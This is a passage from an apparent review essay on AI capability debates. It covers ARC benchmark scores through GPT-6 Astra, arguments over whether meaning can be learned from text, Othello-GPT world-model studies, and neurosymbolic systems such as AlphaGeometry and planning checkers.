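Memorization shouldn't help, because each of the 1,000 puzzles has its own rule and Chollet kept 200 of them secret. Three examples are also too few for a system that needs thousands. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and other things people have to be taught, and rely only on core knowledge in Spelke's sense. Chollet thought developers should build this knowledge into their systems, which is a sufficiency claim. He expected a solution to come from a program that searches for other programs, and wrote that existing machine learning, including deep learning,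 couldn't meaningfully approach the test.

He was frank about its weaknesses. His evidence that people could solve every puzzle was that at least one of three people with high IQs had done so. He also hadn't shown that a good score predicts success at anything else.

### From near zero to 95%

The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying huge numbers of programs made from handwritten operations. The language model GPT-3 scored 0%, and in 2024 the far more capable GPT-4o scored only about 5%, so scale alone seemed to improve scores very little.

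In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, an organization that runs the tests and offers money for solving them. The best score in that year's competition rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The breakthrough was test-time training, which continues to adjust a network's weights during the test, using the examples in each puzzle.

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles, as the rules allowed, but the test puzzles were new. ARC Prize (2025) later called its own test the only one to pinpoint when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". ARC Prize isn't the best judge of its own test, but it is hard to attribute a jump from 5% to 75.7% in one year to training on a few hundred practice puzzles.

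ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 people without special training helped ARC Prize check that the puzzles were solvable. eWeek reported that at launch the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%. By May, o3 had reached 3%. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle by ARC Prize's count. By September 2026 the best score was about 95%.

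The 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe a purely symbolic program that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The score is poor by 2026 standards, but it roughly matches the third-best competition entries of 2025 at a tiny fraction of the price.

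The designers suspect that some of the rise in scores came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could do this. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the secret ones might contain little that is new to the model. As evidence, the paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colors for 3 and 6, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of the score depended on it.

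### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet had suggested that a better test would let the test-taker experiment and would count how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, does something similar with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The score for each level is

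(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished. The human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it. A pseudonymous forum critic, momom2, objects that this method guarantees people a high score. Under this method, the slogan "humans can solve 100%" means that some people could finish each game, not that a typical person could, although six or more people finished many of the games.

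But the scoring doesn't explain the low first results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. ARC Prize stopped a model when it had used five times as many actions as people, so a model that barely finished every level within that limit would still have scored 4%. The models must rarely have got far past the easy opening levels.

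The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recordings and reasoning traces from the two models. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Frogger. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. It never recovered from that mistake on the second level, which depended on pushing objects and matching shapes.

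Scores then climbed quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the ordinary software that manages a model's memory, tools and inputs.

### Two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window. The table gives the scores and total costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, for several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

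| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, even on the lowest setting. Much of its trouble with the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of its earlier work.

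Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software, as her title indicates. That goes too far, because the Provider Adapter gives Astra a better memory but no strategy for the games. Some earlier harnesses did supply strategies. One that researchers at Duke University had built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. (Whether any harness counts as a symbolic part of the system is a separate dispute.)

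The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. But the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person playing a game remembers more than a page of notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

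### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers had expected that even a model that finished a game would need far more exploration than a person. The human figure leaves out people who failed to complete a level, so it's a tougher standard than the median of everyone who tried.

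ARC Prize noticed that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Astra's notes suggest how it achieved that efficiency. It invented a shorthand for each game, writing entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan a series of changes to two colored mechanisms. Marcus (2026), who had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is.

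This is a serious setback for one version of the efficiency claim, that a machine will always need more experience of a new task than a person does. When ARC Prize released its human results in the spring, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, but it can no longer cite that dataset as evidence that AGI has not been achieved.

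### What the score leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but counting actions measures only the experience gained during the game. A model that had practiced on a million similar games would need few actions but still score badly under the formula. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the secret games unlike the public ones. The designers also say they want to discount scores from systems that trained on similar games, but they can't inspect OpenAI's training data.

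Astra's general training is less of a problem than it may seem, because the formula hardly penalizes a system for knowing things that don't help with the task, and most of the internet doesn't help with an unfamiliar game about rotating hubs. The penalty depends mainly on how much of Astra's training was relevant, which outsiders can't determine.

Cost is easier to measure. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who finished. The electricity needed to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Chollet left computing costs out of his main definition but said researchers might want to include them. Prices also tend to fall, so the current cost gap is a weak argument about what machines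 will be able to do.

Cheaper systems are still far behind. ARC Prize bars entrants in its competition from using the internet, so they can't call a model like Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 out of 100 on the competition's hidden games.

The most important objection is that in the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite way to win. ARC Prize itself says that this doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had already warned that tests like Chollet's may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In 2019 Chollet wrote that once machines could solve ARC, researchers could check this by seeing whether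 high scorers are also more useful elsewhere, which is now possible.

### How Chollet changed his mind

In 2019 Chollet called deep learning models "local-generalization systems", though he allowed that later methods derived from them might do better. By 2024 he was harsher, saying on a podcast that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention to language models. Afifi-Sabet repeats the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

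Reasoning models changed part of this view. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists Chollet as benchmark designer, calls reasoning at test time "the key innovation" that gave language models "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems. This is a real concession, because reasoning models are still language models, not the program search with built-in core knowledge that Chollet had recommended. The paper still says that models without such reasoning can only memorize and interpolate, and it reports that the latest of these models do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

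The paper also described a new limit on reasoning models, which it says remain "bound to task-specific training" and do well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and a way to check answers. Around the same time, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI. He kept to this when the improvement came. In September, according to Pixel Magazine, he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

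ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Case and Danger already call a test of open-ended innovation ARC-AGI-4. Such a test would be harder to score because its designers couldn't decide in advance what counts as winning.

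## 2020–2026: Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text can't learn what words mean, however much text it is trained on, because it has no way to connect the words to anything outside the text. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, could press a key in one of ARC Prize's games and see what changed, so its notes were tied to what happened in the game.

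They define the form of language as whatever an observer can record, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. They argue that a language model's training data contain only one side of this relation, the forms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends by using it. A model might have learned standing meanings even if it never intends anything.

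### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

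The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but A may not notice if it replies with the sort of praise B often sends. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will have nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller predict a limit on what the octopus can do only in the bear episode, where they say it could not give A useful advice. Earlier in the story, the octopus fools A, and they claim only that it doesn't mean anything by its replies. A system that gave good advice about the bear would refute the prediction but not the claim about meaning.

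Early GPT models did badly on everyday questions, but any current chatbot can advise someone who has a stick and is facing a bear. This is weaker evidence against the octopus thought experiment than it seems, because the internet is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only the messages of two people who had presumably never met one. But the same difference also weakens the thought experiment, which shows only that this octopus lacks information. A much larger body of text might not lack it.

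In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that became the skeptics' slogan. They meant that the models string words together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Much of their paper concerned other dangers, such as the cost of training and the biases in the training text. That same year, Christopher Potts and five co-authors conceded in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that the best models still lapsed into parrot-like incoherence, but they knew of no definitive reason why later models couldn't understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

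### Meaning from other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller wrongly assume meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and the things it picks out. Nobody can point to justice, and a perpetual motion machine can't exist, yet people understand both terms. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or sell stamps that exist only online. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get the letter delivered.

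On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, and text contains a great deal of evidence about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. On their account, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like, much as people knew part of what "water" means before anyone knew that it was H₂O. To the objection that language models are parrots, they reply that the models have rich internal states that determine what they write.

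The examples show that reference can't be all there is to meaning, but not that a system could have meaning without any reference. Most people have seen a letter and paid for something, so some of the concepts related to "postage stamp" may still need to be connected to things in the world.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might carry information about more than language. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer those concepts from the writing, just as astronomers could learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

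Color words provide a more direct test. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors for color words in text-trained models partly reproduce the way colors are arranged in human perception. But these relations alone don't determine which color is red, because every color on a wheel keeps the same neighbors when the wheel is turned.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a model needs to connect such a layout to what the words refer to. They described small grids in text, used a few examples to show a model what "left" meant, and then asked about related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, got several of the untaught words right. It seems to have already learned how directions relate to one another and to have needed only a few examples to apply them to the grid. The grids were themselves text, so the result doesn't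 show that a model could find the left side of a room.

According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that words can refer to things the speaker has had no contact with. People can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. If so, a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, even though the model couldn't find one in a pile of fruit. The argument seems plausible, and unlike the octopus story, it distinguishes what a word refers to from the ability to recognize that thing.

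### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller had a second example, about programming. Suppose that a system reads a huge amount of code but never sees a program run. Could it work out what a new program will do? They anticipated one reply, which is that code often contains tests:

x = 3
assert x == 3

The second line is an assertion that two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions that are true, so a learner could use them to figure out what the first line does.

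In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much meaning can be learned from text alone. They imagined a learner with access to an oracle that truthfully answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

Their first result is that the learner can work out which expressions are equal if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic. To evaluate 2+6, the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle about each one until it finds a match. It does the same for 5+3. Both searches stop at 8, so the learner knows that the two expressions are equal.

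The second result supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose programs can refer to M, a secret number that may be infinite, and can test whether a number n is less than M. The learner asks about every n up to 1,000, and the answer is always "true". M might be infinite, or it might be 1,001, in which case the answer for 1,001 is "false". Wherever the learner stops asking, the next answer could be "false", so no learner can get every case right for every possible M.

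The proof makes demanding assumptions. The learner has a perfect oracle but must never make a mistake, even about arbitrarily large numbers, and an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also say they prove nothing about natural languages, which they expect to be harder.

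A bigger problem with using the theorem to support Bender and Koller is that a learner that could run the programs would be no better off, because running one with n = 1,000 gives the same "true" that the oracle gives. Like Gold's theorem, this one describes a limit on what anyone can conclude from finitely many examples, and contact with the outside world through running programs doesn't remove that limit.

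### A network that learned Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network that only predicts sequences forms a model of what the sequences describe. It used the board game Othello, a world small enough for researchers to know everything about it. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color.

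Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares. The model was never given the board or the rules. Training reduced the rate at which its first choice of move was illegal from 93% to 0.01%. When they removed every game that opened at square C5, a quarter of the possible games, from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorized games.

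They then used probes to read the color of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output indicated that a single disc had changed color. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

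*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the result with an imaginary bystander that hears your moves in a board game and calls out legal ones. You then find a grid of two kinds of seeds beside it, arranged exactly like the pieces on your board. Anyone who saw this would conclude that the bystander was keeping track of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed the worry that a probe with a hidden layer might have computed some of the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and a linear probe can read them in that form. This encoding suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same calculation works for either side. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the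 Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the layout of the board.

Later work raised doubts about how good the network's model of the game is. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues described it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a version trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. It probably benefited from both more data and more varied data, since Li and colleagues' championship collection had only about 140,000 games and experts avoid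 many legal moves.

Cao and colleagues re-examined the version trained on random games. The probability it gave to illegal moves rose as games went on, but only to about 7%. Using probes, they could also determine from the network's activity whether a move was legal and which rule an illegal move broke. They didn't test whether the network uses that information.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained network relies on when it learns something new. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board position should then give the same label to different orders of moves that produce the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no prior Othello training scored 0.71. Othello training also made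 the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. In four other network designs, it improved the first measure but worsened the second.

They think the networks kept only enough information about the board to find legal moves, because the original training rewarded nothing else. When they trained networks to draw the board, the positions drawn were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. This doesn't contradict the probe results, since a network can contain information about the board without using it to learn a new task.

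### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues also ran an experiment very close to Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but Newton later explained them with a law of force:

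F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the true forces, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

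*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it couldn't compute forces. In smaller experiments on the same problem, making the vectors larger helped little, and adding data helped less and less.

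Liu and colleagues gave their networks the actual coordinates, with some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned then depended on how far back they could look. With 100 past positions, a network's activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. The reason is easy to see from an approximation that physicists use to simulate motion:

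next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that has just the last two positions must find the acceleration, which depends on the force, because nothing else is missing.

Liu and colleagues call this a minimal bias, but they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The networks with longer memories also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone would favor the ellipse. This is a problem for the view that good enough prediction must eventually uncover the underlying law. The problem is smaller for language models, which can learn Newton's law from textbooks, and an ellipse is hardly a superficial pattern.

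### When text isn't the only input

Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems trained only on form, and developers now train leading models on much more than form. A captioned photograph links the word "coconut" to the look of a coconut, a link the octopus lacked, though recognizing objects still falls far short of a baby's intuitive physics. When developers run a model's programs and reward the ones that work, the model gets the evidence about outcomes that Bender and Koller withheld in their programming example. When people rate its answers, it gets some evidence about what they wanted, though a rating carries much less information than a conversation.

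The 2020 argument therefore doesn't apply to these systems, so their successes can't refute it. The best evidence on what models can learn from text alone still comes from older models like GPT-3 and small networks like Othello-GPT.

One part of the argument still holds in the Othello case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) analyzes understanding in terms of an internal model and "bridge principles" that connect the model to what it represents. For Othello-GPT, these include the convention about which word names which square. The researchers supplied that convention, and the network couldn't have learned it from the games. Othello looks the same if you turn the board halfway around, so a list of moves can't show which corner is A1.

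A skeptic can fairly say that the network doesn't know what "A1" refers to. But two people could play a whole game by mail without noticing that their boards were turned opposite ways, and it would be odd to say that either didn't understand the moves.

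## 2022–2026: Reasoning failures and the case for hybrid systems

Bender and Koller doubted that a model could learn what words refer to, while Gary Marcus questioned whether it could keep track of what it had just read. When he tested GPT-2, it gave the right kind of answer, a number or a place, but the wrong one. He told it that there were six frogs on a log, that two left and that three joined, and it put the number now on the log at seventeen. He told it that someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and it said the clothes were "at my mom's house".

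Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, proposed a remedy with four parts:

- a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, architecture
- a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal
- reasoning that uses this knowledge
- cognitive models, which record who and what is in a situation and change as it changes, much as a video game keeps track of a character's location and health

His central claim was that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2" and be unreliable whenever circumstances differed from their training data. Current chatbots can count the frogs, but that doesn't refute him outright, because a network might learn internal models, as Othello-GPT partly did. However, he also thought that more data and better network designs wouldn't be enough, and the models that first got such questions right differed from GPT-2 largely in having both.

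### Six kinds of hybrid

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids into six types in a 2020 lecture.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | Any language model |
| 2 | A symbolic search program asks a network for advice | AlphaGo, which played Go |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system divide the work | A network describes a picture, and a program answers questions about it |
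| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the network's training data | A network learns calculus from problems that software generated |
| 5 | Rules are part of the network's weights and its measure of error | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | The network itself reasons symbolically | None, according to Kautz |

*Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) notes that some would consider it a stretch to call the first type neurosymbolic. If the first type counts, GPT-2 was already neurosymbolic, and no language model's success could be evidence against hybrids. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts language models that pass subtasks to other programs in the third type. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still describes the sixth type as an ideal.

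### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described AlphaGeometry, a hybrid system from Google DeepMind whose parts are easy to tell apart. It proves theorems about points, lines and circles. For example, it could be asked to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the premises until it has the proof or runs out of new conclusions.
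2. If it runs out, a language model suggests one new point, such as D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the extra fact that BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match.

The steps repeat until the engine finds a proof or the system stops without one. The engine makes all the deductions, and the network's only job is to add points. It is hard to write rules for adding points because there are infinitely many to choose from.

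The engine also produced the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and used the engine to derive conclusions from them. They then traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point served as an example of a useful addition. The network trained on 100 million of these theorems, about 9 million of which had added points, and on no human proofs. AlphaGeometry therefore belongs to Kautz's third type when it runs and to his fourth when it trains.

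The test was 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Later work suggests that the network contributes less than the 11 problems it seems to add. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined a similar engine with an older technique that turns geometry into polynomial equations. This combination solved 21 problems on a laptop, with no network. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues present an engine that runs about 20 times faster and solved 25 problems when it added points at random. Preferring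 promising points, such as those where three lines meet, raised the total to 28. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong.

On these problems, a faster engine and a lot of guessing could replace the network. That makes AlphaGeometry stronger evidence for symbolic deduction than for combining it with learning. The test is small, though, and Duan and colleagues consider most of its problems fairly easy, so good suggestions may matter more on harder ones.

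Later systems kept the symbolic engine but relied more on language models. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2, which uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models, solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems from a 25-year period, up from 54%. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language model that works through a problem by calling a symbolic engine. It solved 44 of 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry2 used. The language model's earlier training, which that figure excludes, is presumably why so few examples were enough.

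### Changes that shouldn't matter

AlphaGeometry's engine would work just as well if every point were renamed. Several critics of language models have tested whether changing such details affects the models' performance.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models on planning problems. In Blocksworld, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A "mystery" version keeps the rules but uses misleading words, so that picking up a block might become "attack". In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems and less than 5% of the mystery ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% and 52.8%, but its score fell to about 24% on plain problems that needed at least 20 steps.

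The group's remedy is a hybrid system called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, a symbolic checker lists the plan's faults, and the model tries again until a plan passes. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argues that this can match o1 for less money, with a guarantee that any accepted plan works. It also concedes some ground to o1, describing it as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers.

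The title "LLMs Still Can't Plan" is out of date for newer models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with three leading symbolic planners on eight kinds of problem from a planning competition. The planners had 30 minutes per task. The best language model solved 35 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, and the best planner solved 29. With the names scrambled, GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none, while GPT-5 got worse by much less. These results weaken Kambhampati's doubts about planning more than they weaken his case for a checker, because a language model's output, unlike a planner's, isn't correct by construction.

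Thomas McCoy and four colleagues, including Griffiths, looked for the same weakness in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

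McCoy and his colleagues repeated the tests on o1 in 2024. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of a task, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect but not removed it. They had predicted the weakness from how the models are trained before they measured it, which makes this one of the better supported criticisms. The weakness doesn't imply that the models can't reason, since people also read probable sentences more easily.

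Apple researchers tried school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates, then made 50 versions of the set with new names and numbers. Scores varied from one version to another, and most models did worse than on the original problems. The variation is weak evidence. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will, on sets of 100 questions, have a standard deviation of

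√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points. Among 50 such sets, a gap of about 13 points between the best and worst is what chance would produce, and many of Apple's gaps were about that size.

Apple's other experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers added a remark to math problems that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview. Students might make the same mistake, since they could reasonably suspect that a teacher had mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, but Apple didn't test any students. The newest model tested was o1-preview, so the study is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

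### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), varied the size of a puzzle rather than its wording. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. Reasoning models solved small towers but failed at around eight disks, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning.

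A reply called "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the reply as a joke, largely written by an AI and full of errors. The argument about space is weak for ten disks, because 1,023 moves at ten tokens each take about 10,000 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. The objection about the river puzzles is correct, but it affects only the larger ones, and one of the models made mistakes within about five moves on small ones that do have solutions.

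Small errors explain part of the breakdown. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the 8-disk puzzle without a mistake 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁵), but the 10-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, the figures fall to 8% and nearly zero. A collapse can therefore come from slightly unreliable execution of a correct method. This doesn't explain why the models stopped early, and a skeptic can add that an ordinary program makes no errors.

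In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. The model was unreliable, but a program around it could correct its errors. Letting a model write and run a short program also solves the puzzle, which is why Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, stresses that Apple hadn't allowed code.

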